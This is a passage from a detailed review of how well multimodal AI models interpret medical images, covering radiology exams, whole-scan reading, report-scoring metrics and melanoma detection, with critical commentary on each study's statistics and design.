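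Models that had to interpret the images themselves did much worse. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that 17.3% of seven models' 2,520 answers were correct. Gemini 2.0 had the highest accuracy at 29.2%, ChatGPT-4o reached 23.3%, and LLaVA-Med, an open model trained for medicine, reached 10.6%.

OpenAI's o1 clearly outperformed GPT-4 on the Case of the Day quiz of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Hou et al. gave several models 95 questions from the society's 2024 meeting, as Morton describes in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*. GPT-4 answered 39 correctly (41%) and o1 answered 56 (59%), while two senior radiologists answered 55 and 63. News coverage described o1 as on par with experts, but the study is too small to establish that. With 95 questions, o1's score has a confidence interval of roughly 49% to 69%, and two radiologists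 may not be representative of the profession. o1 could therefore be considerably better or worse than a typical radiologist.

### The Japanese board examination

A group at the University of Tokyo has the longest record of testing models on a single exam, the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination. Candidates need at least five years of training. Nearly every question includes images, and every question the group used has five options. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download the exam papers, so the questions are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

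The group ran every question twice, with and without the images. The table combines results from *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, which covered 233 questions, and a follow-up, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), which covered 327.

| Model | Questions | With images | Without images |
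|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 233 | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 233 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 233 | 55% | 57% |
| o3 | 233 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 327 | 75% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 327 | 77% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 327 | 85% | 74% |

Most of the rise also appears in the right-hand column, where the models answered without the images, so it came from knowing more radiology or from reasoning better about the patient's history and the five options. Even o3's five-point gain from the images was within the range of chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain was outside that range and was largest on MRI, where the images raised accuracy from 49% to 67%.

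Images helped Gemini 3 Pro more than GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro got 84 of the 327 questions wrong without images and 48 with them, so the images removed about four in ten of its errors, compared with about one in ten for GPT-5.1. Miki and colleagues also replaced the images in the 94 usable questions from the 2025 exam with images from other questions. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 83 to 65, below the 72 it got with no images. This is good evidence that the content of the images affected its answers.

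A model can choose the right diagnosis and still misread the image. One 2025 question showed a cyst on a pregnant woman's left ovary, with a nodule in its wall that looked like cancer. All four models in the follow-up chose the right answer, a benign endometriotic cyst. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule's smooth margin and its appearance on a diffusion scan, and explained why pregnancy made a harmless cause likely. Two of five newly qualified radiologists got the question wrong.

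Those five radiologists also provided the human comparison for the 2025 questions. They scored between 65% and 83%, with a mean of 72%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%. The 95% interval for 88% of 94 questions runs from about 80% to 93%, so the model scored above the radiologists' average but not clearly above the best of them. The human scores are also approximate, because the radiologists reconstructed their answers from memory or notes three months after the exam and redid any question they had forgotten. They may have forgotten things since August or looked them up, so their scores could be too low or too high.

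### Fifty hard cases without a history

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tests diagnosis without a clinical history or answer options. The team collected cases from radiologists and residents at several institutions, and two board-certified radiologists chose 50: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each case had to be difficult and have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. A reverse image search found no public copies, and the team has kept the cases private to keep them out of training data.

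Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read all 50 cases. In August 2025 the team submitted the same cases to five models through their public web interfaces, using modes that produce intermediate reasoning before the answer. The team ran each model on the full set three times, with a different person running each round. Experts who did not know the source of an answer gave 1 point for the exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

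| Group | Overall (95% interval) | CT | MRI | X-ray | Average implied by the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% (75–90) | 79% | 98% | 89% | 87% |
| Trainees | 45% (39–52) | 57% | 58% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 30% (20–42) | 22% | 45% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% (19–39) | 29% | 35% | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 23% (14–33) | 19% | 33% | 22% | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% (6–19) | 8% | 23% | 8% | 12% |
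| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% (0–3) | 1% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The gap between the radiologists and the best model is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro relative to each other means nothing, since one percentage point is half a case.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had both scored far higher on the Japanese exam than on RadLE, and neither model got worse in the few months between the tests. o3 could answer two-thirds of the exam questions without seeing the images, but RadLE provides no text that would make this possible. RadLE's cases are also deliberately harder, so GPT-5's 30% score is not an estimate of its accuracy on routine cases such as broken wrists and pneumonia.

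The prompt may have cost the models some points too. It asked for "the single most specific final diagnosis" on one line and forbade any explanation or statement of uncertainty. A radiologist torn between two diseases would normally report both. Under these rules a model that had narrowed the case to two candidates and picked the wrong one looks the same as a model that had no idea. (RadLE 2.0, a later version with 200 cases, lets models answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.)

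### Figures that do not add up

The last column of the table averages each group's CT, MRI and X-ray scores, weighted by the number of cases. For all five models, this average matches the overall score. The trainees' reported overall score is 45%, which no weighting of their scores on the three image types (57%, 58% and 53%) can produce. Their scores by body system in the paper are also too high to give 45%, ranging from 52% to 59% with an average of about 55%. The radiologists' figures differ by less, with a weighted average of 87% against a reported 83%.

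The headline score of 45% for the trainees may be wrong, because two breakdowns both point to about 56%. Only the team's raw scores could show which figure is right. If the trainees did score about 56%, the August 2025 models were even further behind them than the paper reports.

Two tables also disagree on the number of paediatric cases, with one listing ten and the other six. The reported statistic for the Friedman test, which checks whether several groups differ across the same cases, is 336, but with 50 cases and seven groups it cannot exceed 50 × 6 = 300. The reported effect size would give exactly 336 with 100 cases (0.56 × 100 × 6), so the analysis may have counted every case twice. If so, the corrected value is 168, which would still be very strong evidence that the groups differ. The broad finding still holds despite these errors, but any claim that depends on the exact trainee score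 is unreliable.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the trainees

One such claim appeared in November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested the new model on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. The model scored 25.5 points, or 51%, in one run through the web interface. In three runs through the API, the interface for programmers, with reasoning set to high, it scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points, an average of 57%.

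The improvement over GPT-5's 30% is large and probably real. In one case of acute appendicitis, GPT-5 had considered two kinds of bowel obstruction and Crohn's disease, and gave the wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five similar conditions.

The lead over trainees could be due to chance. The web run's score of 51% on 50 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 64%, which includes the trainees' 45%. The interval for the API average, roughly 43% to 70%, also includes it. Running the same 50 cases three times reduces the noise from the model's own variability, but not the uncertainty from which cases are in the set. The announcement does not include a paired, case-by-case comparison. If the trainees' true score was 56%, the web run was behind them and the API runs were level.

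The paper describes the four trainees as ranging from first-year residents upwards, so "trainee level" covers a wide span of skill. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have performed roughly as well as these four trainees on these 50 cases, but well below the radiologists.

### Longer reasoning and repeated runs

Datta and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 was more accurate when it reasoned for longer. They used the API to set its reasoning effort to low, medium and high. The average time per case rose from 10.5 seconds at low effort to 65.6 seconds at high effort, while accuracy was 25% at low and medium effort and 26% at high effort. They conclude that longer reasoning has limited diagnostic benefit, but with 50 cases, the test could have missed a gain of several percentage points.

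A larger study makes it hard to argue that reasoning contributes nothing. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) includes 679 radiology cases, on which GPT-5 scored 24.0% with minimal reasoning and 30.9% with medium, and the two intervals do not overlap. Both this result and RadLE's could be right, because the studies used different cases and different reasoning settings ("minimal" is a step below RadLE's "low").

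The models also ranked differently on these cases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.5%, behind both GPT-5 at medium effort and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 25.6%. On RadLE and the Japanese exam, Gemini 3 Pro was far ahead of the most closely related GPT and Claude models tested. A single leaderboard is therefore not enough to choose a model for medical images.

RadLE also tested how stable the answers were by running each model three times. Agreement between runs, measured with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.61 for o3, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.41 for Grok-4. Claude Opus 4.1's kappa was about zero because the model scored only 1%. It got zero marks for nearly every case in every run, so its runs agreed no more than chance would predict. RadLE's description of this result as poor reproducibility is therefore misleading.

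The statistic compares only the marks the answers received, so two different wrong diagnoses of the same case count as agreement. GPT-5 may therefore have changed its diagnosis more often than 0.64 suggests. On the Japanese exam, which has only five options per question, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer to 80 of 94 questions in all five runs.

### How the models go wrong

To find out why the models failed, Datta and colleagues read the models' reasoning and sorted the errors into types. All their examples come from GPT-5.

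| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Misses a visible abnormality | Overlooks the ballooning end of a ureter, the tube that drains a kidney |
| Over-detection | Reports something that is not there | Finds many cysts in the normal kidneys of the same patient |
| Mislocalisation | Sees the abnormality in the wrong place | Notices a cyst in the chest but fails to place it in the heart's right atrium |
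| Misinterpretation | Sees the finding and draws the wrong conclusion | Spots a raised collarbone and diagnoses a dislocated shoulder |
| Premature closure | Stops at the first plausible diagnosis | Names a disease of the brainstem from one finding and misses an inherited malformation |
| Discordance | Contradicts its own description | Describes over-inflated lungs, then calls the X-ray normal |

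The first three are errors of perception, the next two of interpretation and the last of communication. The team also describes four biases known from studies of human doctors. GPT-5 kept an early guess about a child's hip even after identifying evidence against it (anchoring). It favoured common acute conditions such as pneumonia when the chest images showed rarer ones (availability). In a patient with liver disease, it focused on a harmless artefact in the spleen and overlooked the shrunken liver (inattention). In a foot with two abnormal connections between bones, it identified both but then named only one, probably because it had been prompted to give a single diagnosis (framing).

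This vocabulary for errors is useful, but the paper does not count how often each error occurred, so it gives no figure to support its claim that under-detection was especially prevalent. A more basic problem, which the team partly acknowledges, is that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The written reasoning also cannot reveal visual information that the encoder held but the answer left out.

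In a study by Miki and colleagues, two radiologists rated each model's description of the images on the 2025 exam and classified the 109 worst by type of error. In 47 the model had described a lesion that did not exist, in 37 it had found the abnormality but described it badly, and in 22 it had missed the abnormality. In the other three, all from GPT-5.1, it had ignored the images. Invented lesions may be more common on an exam because the question indicates what sort of problem to expect. Of the 109 descriptions, 35 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 from GPT-5.1, 27 from Claude Opus 4.5 and 13 from Gemini 3 Pro.

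### Tests from late 2026

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also scores image interpretation separately from answer accuracy. It used 198 multiple-choice questions with images, from Chinese professional exams and public quizzes in English. Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.9% correctly and GPT-5.2 71.7%. Two radiologists also checked each explanation the models gave. All the models named the type of scan and the part of the body almost perfectly, and made their errors in later steps. Gemini 3 Pro explicitly identified the abnormality in 88.4% of cases.

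Oddly, the radiologists credited the model with locating the abnormality in 95.5% of cases, so in at least 14 cases they accepted a location for something it had not clearly identified. Such scores are best treated as approximate. Some of the English questions have also been publicly available online, a problem the closed RadLE set was meant to avoid.

For newer models, the most detailed evidence comes from pathology, where an expert selects views of a tissue sample under a microscope. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four proprietary and 28 open models on 436 teaching cases. Four pathologists independently photographed each sample, then agreed on the most representative views, typically five per case. The models usually also received the name of the organ the sample came from. They had to name the disease in their own words, and earned half a point for naming a different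 disease from the same family.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.2 out of 100, GPT-5.6-sol 43.5, and the best open model 34.7. The automated grader was stricter than the people who checked a sample of its grading, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.3% when it had ten options to choose from. The wrong options included the diseases that pathologists most often confuse with the right one. When these were included, the proprietary models picked them in a third or more of their errors.

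Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on 800 cases from published atlases. On the 347 diseases that appear in both sets, the proprietary models scored an average of 13 points lower on the atlas cases under the strictest multiple-choice scoring, which requires a correct answer in every order of the options. The team had expected the atlas cases to be easier, since atlas editors choose typical pictures. The atlas cases have fewer views, different image reproduction and different wrong options, and the team could not separate the effects of these differences.

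Some errors are also more harmful than others, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Confusing two harmless growths may change nothing for the patient, but calling a cancer harmless can delay treatment. On the teaching cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classed 11.4% of the malignant or very early cancers as benign or as no tumour, compared with 33.6% for GPT-5.6-luna.

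## Finding abnormalities and writing reports on whole scans

A radiologist who opens a new scan doesn't know whether anything is wrong with the patient, whereas in a quiz case something is known to be wrong. On a whole scan, the model has to detect any abnormality, locate it, and identify what is normal.

A model that checks a scan for many findings can wrongly flag a large share of healthy people, even if it is rarely wrong about any one finding. Suppose a model checks a chest X-ray for 14 findings and wrongly reports each of them in 5% of the people who don't have it. If these errors are independent, 49% of healthy people will get a clean report (0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times).

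### Lung nodules on chest X-rays

AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a study in which Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University tested six models on 247 chest X-rays. CT had confirmed a single nodule in 154 of the patients, and the other 93 had none. One model, CheXpert Plus, received no text. The prompt for the other five asked for a "concise report" and did not mention nodules. Two radiologists then noted whether each report mentioned a nodule.

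| Model | Type | Reported a nodule when there was one | Reported a nodule when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | Radiology | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RadVLM | Radiology | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General-purpose | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General-purpose | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 5.2% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus | Radiology | 0.6% | 4.3% |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often on X-rays without them than on X-rays with them. GPT-4o-mini reported them equally often on both. A nodule reported by either model was therefore no evidence that the patient had one. RadVLM and MedGemma missed about 90% or more of the nodules, but they never reported one in a patient who had none.

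The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across, nearly three times the 6 mm in the earlier image-resizing example, so shrinking the image is unlikely to be the main cause. The prompt may have contributed, because a chatbot asked to be concise might leave out a faint nodule that a radiologist would mention in a report without being asked about it.

In *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about nodules. Their results cover 83 X-rays from Moscow, 38 with nodules of 6 to 30 mm. Four general-purpose models and the search chatbot Perplexity detected 32% to 47% of the nodules and correctly found no nodules in 71% to 93% of the normal X-rays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate of the five, detecting 12 nodules with three false alarms.

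These models did better than the two general-purpose models tested in Kobe, but they were also larger and were tested on different X-rays, so the prompt may not be the reason. They still fell well short of conventional detection programs, for which Khovanova and colleagues cite published sensitivities of 77% to 88% and specificities of 89% to 96% for nodules. Neither study included a leading model from 2026.

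### Bone lesions: finding them and judging them

A much larger test from Türkiye, *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026), used newer models on 3,646 bone X-rays from a public dataset, about half of them with a tumour. Four of the five models were general-purpose and the fifth was MedGemma. Each model received one X-ray at a time, with the patient's age and sex, and was asked whether there was a lesion and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant.

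| Model | Lesions detected | Normal X-rays cleared | Benign tumours called benign | Malignant tumours called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 64.2% | 28.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 79.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 59.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 53.0% | 85.1% |

ChatGPT 5.2 was clearly the best at detection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost every lesion because it reported one on almost every X-ray, including 96% of the normal ones.

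On the second question, no model found most of the malignant tumours without also raising many false alarms. ChatGPT 5.2 identified only 66 of the 228 malignant tumours, though about 69% of its "malignant" answers were right, based on its published sensitivity and F1 score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 194, but the same calculation suggests that it called about 1,800 X-rays malignant, roughly half of the set, and that only 11% of those answers were right.

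Some of these differences may come from the models' different thresholds for answering yes. Using 100 separate X-rays, the researchers chose a prompt that kept every model to the answer format, but they did not tune it for accuracy. The prompt also forbade any explanation. A different prompt might have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more cautious or ChatGPT 5.2 less so.

The even split between tumours and normal X-rays also makes the models' flags look more reliable than they would be if lesions were rarer. If only one X-ray in 100 showed a lesion, ChatGPT 5.2, the best detector of the five, would flag about 901 of every 10,000 patients at the rates in the table. Only 69 of those patients, or about one in 13, would have a lesion.

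### From key images to the whole scan

A bone or chest X-ray is a single picture, but a CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices that a radiologist scrolls back and forth through while changing the brightness. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark pairs teaching cases with routine hospital cases, converted each hospital scan into a video. A radiologist chose the brightness setting that best showed the disease, and software exported the stack at 512 × 512 pixels and ten frames per second. Models that accept video received the file, and the others received its frames as separate pictures. In a second version, the models received only every fifth frame.

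The median case had 163 frames. At 256 visual tokens per frame, as in Gemma 3, that would be about 42,000 tokens, and a lesion visible on three slices would account for fewer than 800. MedGemma 4B and Llama 4 Scout could not process the full set because it exceeded their context windows or the available memory.

The table gives the average scores, out of 3, for the four proprietary models on the 360 hospital cases.

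| Model | History only | History and key images | History and every fifth frame | History and all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All four did best with the radiologist's key images, typically two per case. With all frames, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than it had with no images, while the other three still did better than they had with none. Of the eight models that could take either all the frames or a fifth of them, six did no better with all the frames.

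When GPT-4o was given all frames instead of key images, its score rose on 110 of the 360 cases and fell on 129. Its answers about the same patients differed substantially, but its average score changed little because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot pick out the slices that matter. That is plausible, since the key images were exactly those slices, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. The videos went through lossy compression, which the still pictures may not have, and a model may process a video frame less thoroughly than a separate picture. The whole-scan condition was easier than real work in one respect, because a radiologist who knew the diagnosis had set the brightness to suit it.

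All ten models date from 2024 or 2025. The benchmark is good evidence that scores on key images overstated what those models could do with a whole scan. The size of the gap for models of late 2026 is unknown.

### Scoring a written report

Radiologists usually write a report that describes the findings and then sums up what they mean. To test a model on this task, researchers compare its draft with a radiologist's report on the same scan. When there are thousands of drafts, they need a program to make the comparisons.

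The oldest scores, such as BLEU from machine translation, count the words and short phrases that a draft shares with the reference. If the radiologist wrote "there is no pneumothorax", meaning no air has leaked around the lung, a draft that says "there is a pneumothorax" shares three of the four words but is dangerously wrong. "Both lungs are fully expanded" shares no words with the original but is consistent with it.

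Later metrics extract the medical content from the reports before comparing them. RadGraph F1, for example, compares the findings in the two reports and relations such as which part of the lung each finding belongs to. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) used it to score 3,000 sets of findings written by RadVLM, which averaged 0.251 out of 1. But such metrics can still count a missed emergency and a missed sign of ageing as equal errors.

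*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) weights each finding by how much it matters to the patient. GPT-5.2 lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each a weight w: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change treatment, 0.25 if it is only worth noting, and 0 if it is expected at the patient's age. Hardened deposits in the aorta have a weight of 0 at age 75 but may have a weight of 0.5 at 25.

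A finding that appears in both reports earns credit. If the draft gets a detail wrong in a way that could affect treatment, such as the side of the body, that adds 0.5 to an error total e, and the credit becomes

w × w / (w + e)

The score is the total credit minus the weights of any invented findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report. A further formula keeps negative results above −1.

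In an invented case, the radiologist reports a tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening build-up of air around the lung (weight 1), and a lung nodule (weight 0.5). Possible drafts would score as follows:

| Draft report | Score |
|---|---|
| Both findings, correctly described | 1.00 |
| Both findings, but the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 |
| The pneumothorax only | 0.67 |
| The nodule only | 0.33 |
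| "Normal" | 0 |
| Neither finding, and an invented emergency | −0.50 |

The zero is a sensible choice because a radiologist can start from a template for a normal scan, so a draft with a negative score is worse than no draft. Scoring the second row above the third is more debatable, because treating the wrong side of the chest could kill the patient. Baharoon and colleagues argue that such a draft deserves partial credit because it still directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality, but this assumes that a radiologist will check the image.

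They also built a test of 30 comparisons on which three chest radiologists had agreed. CRIMSON ranked the drafts correctly in all 30, GREEN (an earlier metric based on a language model) in ten and BLEU in four. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same team designed the metric and the test around the same principles. On 50 older cases in which six radiologists had counted the significant errors, CRIMSON's rank correlation with their counts was 0.61 to 0.71, depending on the type of draft, and GREEN's was 0.62 to 0.70. CRIMSON did better on another measure of correlation, but its lead was far smaller than on the team's own test.

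All these metrics are limited because they compare the model's report with the radiologist's report rather than with the scan. A model therefore loses points for mentioning a visible finding that the radiologist left out, and the Cambridge comparison of image labels with report labels suggests that this could happen often.

### The ReXrank leaderboard

Public collections of X-rays and reports may be in a model's training data. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets up a leaderboard that tests models on three public datasets and a private set of 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 sites in the United States. Developers submit a model, and the organisers run it on all four datasets and score its reports with eight metrics. The model's inputs include the patient's age and the reason for the scan.

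When the ranking launched in November 2024, it covered 16 models, nearly all of them medical. The entry labelled GPT-4V was actually GPT-4o, and it consistently did worse than MedVersa, a medical model that came first on the private set.

The leaderboard ranks models by RadCliQ, a composite metric that includes BLEU. Baharoon and colleagues, from the same Harvard laboratory, later compared RadCliQ with the six radiologists' error counts and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 to 0.35. Keeping the cases private protects against memorised answers, but the metric is still weak, so small differences in rank mean little.

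GPT-4o is also long out of date. A more recent comparison comes from Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) concede that leading general-purpose models and specialist chest models beat their own model on individual metrics in a few benchmarks for chest X-ray reports. They attribute this partly to real room for improvement and partly to metrics that reward wording over clinical correctness. The second explanation suits the company, but the evidence on RadCliQ and BLEU gives it some support.

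### What radiologists accept

Asking radiologists to judge the drafts avoids the problem with automatic metrics, but it is slow and expensive. General-purpose models did poorly in early results. In a 2025 study covered in EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*, four radiologists ranked chest X-ray reports written by a specialist model, radiologists and GPT-4V, and placed GPT-4V's last 73.6% of the time.

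In a 2026 paper in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Hong and colleagues compared a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5, with Harrison.Rad 1, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX. According to Mall and colleagues, every radiologist preferred Harrison.Rad 1, choosing its report between 39.2% and 66.5% of the time. They chose Gemini 2.5's least often, between 5.7% and 9.4% of the time. Seah, in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, adds that the study used 212 chest X-rays and that radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports, compared with 16% to 57% for the other systems.

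Seah and Mall both write for the company whose model won. Hong's account in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* provides a partial check. It describes a comparison with the same design, apparently the same study, and puts acceptability at 28% to 67% across the four models. The two accounts are consistent if Hong was quoting each model's average and Seah the extremes among individual radiologists. In that case, "up to 75.5%" would be the acceptability rate given by the most lenient radiologist.

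Gemini 2.5's reports were the least popular, but they had the second-lowest hallucination rate. Hong uses "hallucination" for statements with no basis in what the model received, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. Mall and colleagues put Gemini 2.5's rate at 10.8%, compared with 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1, while MAIRA-2 reached 19.3% and MedRAX 53.8%. Gemini 2.5's reports may have been unpopular because of what they left out, which would match the low sensitivity of general-purpose models in the nodule studies, but the published preferences don't include reasons.

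MedRAX had the worst rate here, but it tied for the highest accuracy in the Moscow nodule study, where it only had to return the probability that a nodule was present and used specialist classifiers to do so. Doing well on one yes-or-no question seems to be weak evidence that a system can write a trustworthy report.

Acceptance rates also need a human baseline, because radiologists don't accept everything their colleagues write. Mall and colleagues report that 113 participants at a 2025 event run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology rated reports without knowing who had written them. The participants found 79.6% of the radiologists' reports acceptable, compared with 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's. Hong points out that correcting a report can be as much work as writing one, so an unacceptable draft can take more time than it saves.

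## Diagnosing skin conditions from photographs

Anyone with a phone can photograph a mole and send it to a chatbot. Researchers have tested how well this works using quite different tasks. Some ask the model whether a dark spot is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, or something harmless. Others ask it to sort a lesion into one of several listed classes. A third task, open diagnosis, asks the model to name a rash or growth without a list. The reference label for open diagnosis is often a dermatologist's opinion instead of a biopsy result.

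The pictures also differ. An ordinary photograph shows what a patient can see, while dermoscopy uses a skin microscope to produce a magnified image that shows pigment patterns the naked eye misses. Few patients own such a microscope, yet many of the tests use only dermoscopy images.

### Two opposite verdicts on melanoma

*Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cirone and colleagues, 2024) concluded that GPT-4V could accurately tell melanomas from harmless moles. But *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* (Sattler, Chetla and colleagues, 2025), published in the same journal, concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable for diagnosing melanoma.

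Cirone's team used ordinary close-up images from a public test set, the website DermNet and textbooks. They wrote 20 prompts and tried each on three images, giving 60 answers per model. GPT-4V got 85% right and LLaVA 45%. The letter gives no sensitivity or specificity, and readers can't work them out because it omits the number of answers about harmless moles. The 60 answers also mix several tasks. Some prompts asked the model to tell a melanoma from a mole of the same colour or diameter, while others tested whether it could detect that someone had rotated, recoloured or drawn on the image.

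Sattler and colleagues ran a simpler and much larger test. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo whether dermoscopic images from HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000, showed melanoma, yes or no. Their confidence intervals imply that they used about 500 melanomas and 500 other lesions. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 18.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo had 76.3% and 32.9%. GPT-4o therefore answered "melanoma" for about 89% of the images, although only about half showed melanoma. If one lesion in 100 were a melanoma, only about one in 85 of GPT-4o's "melanoma" answers would be right.

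The studies differ in model, type of image and prompt, any of which could explain part of the disagreement. The main reason is probably that Cirone and colleagues' test contained little that would expose false alarms. Their summary of GPT-4V's answers consists mostly of correctly identified melanomas, and GPT-4o would also have looked excellent if judged on melanomas alone. When they darkened the pigment of a harmless mole, both of their models called it a melanoma. If this explanation is right, the two sets of results are compatible, even though the studies reach different conclusions.

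Sattler and colleagues also tested how the wording of the prompt affected GPT-4o, using about 1,000 further images without melanoma. The model correctly ruled out melanoma in 25% of them when it had to choose between two answers, and in 7% when it was asked an open question, which a patient is more likely to ask. The false-positive rates printed beside these results don't match them and seem to be copied from the main test.

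GPT-4V didn't always lean towards diagnosing cancer, however. *Diagnostic performance of generative pretrained transformer -4 with vision technology* (Block, Powers and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five dermatologists on 125 biopsy-confirmed lesions from one dermatologist's practice, 63 of them malignant. Given an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image of each lesion, GPT-4V correctly identified 66.7% of the cancers and 79.0% of the benign lesions. The dermatologists identified 87.0% of the cancers and 63.2% of the benign lesions. Overall accuracy was similar, at 72.8% for GPT-4V and 75.6% for the dermatologists, but GPT-4V advised a biopsy for only 45 of the 63 cancers, fewer than any of the dermatologists did.

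### GPT-5 misses more melanomas

The results from 2023 and 2024 cover GPT-4V, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. In *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images*, Wang, Amugo and colleagues (2025) repeated the yes-or-no test with GPT-5 on 250 melanomas and 250 benign lesions from HAM10000. GPT-5 correctly classified 65.1% of the melanomas and 76.8% of the benign lesions. Its balanced accuracy was about 71%, up from 58% for GPT-4o, though the two teams drew different samples and Sattler's "not melanoma" group included another skin cancer.

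That is progress in telling the lesions apart, but GPT-5 missed about a third of the melanomas, while GPT-4o missed 3%. For someone deciding whether to see a doctor, a missed melanoma is more dangerous than a false alarm. The F1 score doesn't show this difference between the models, since it was about 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. Answering "melanoma" every time would have scored 0.67.

Wang, Amugo and colleagues put more weight on another result, that the right diagnosis was included 96.6% of the time when GPT-5 could list three possibilities. This is weak evidence that the model can recognise a melanoma, because a list with both "melanoma" and "mole" on it is correct whichever the lesion is. GPT-5 ranked melanoma first for only 50.4% of the melanomas.

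Models of the same period can also err in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a review, describes a comparison on 807 images of melanomas and moles in which GPT-4o had high sensitivity and low specificity, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the reverse. A person who switches from GPT-4o to Gemini may therefore get fewer false alarms but more missed melanomas.

### Sorting lesions into seven classes

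A yes-or-no question about melanoma might push a model towards "yes" by mentioning the disease. *Evaluating GPT-4o for Automated Classification of Skin Lesions Using the HAM10000 Dataset* (Chetla, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking GPT-4o to choose from a list of all seven classes in the collection. The study used 100 dermoscopic images per class, selected in 2024. One version of the prompt also included the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

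| True class | Named correctly, image only | Named correctly, with patient details |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 95% | 83% |
| Vascular lesion | 40% | 31% |
| Dermatofibroma (a harmless firm bump) | 33% | 46% |
| Basal cell carcinoma (a common, slow-growing cancer) | 24% | 37% |
| Mole | 19% | 15% |
| Benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth) | 7% | 1% |
| Actinic keratosis (sun damage that can turn cancerous) | 1% | 3% |

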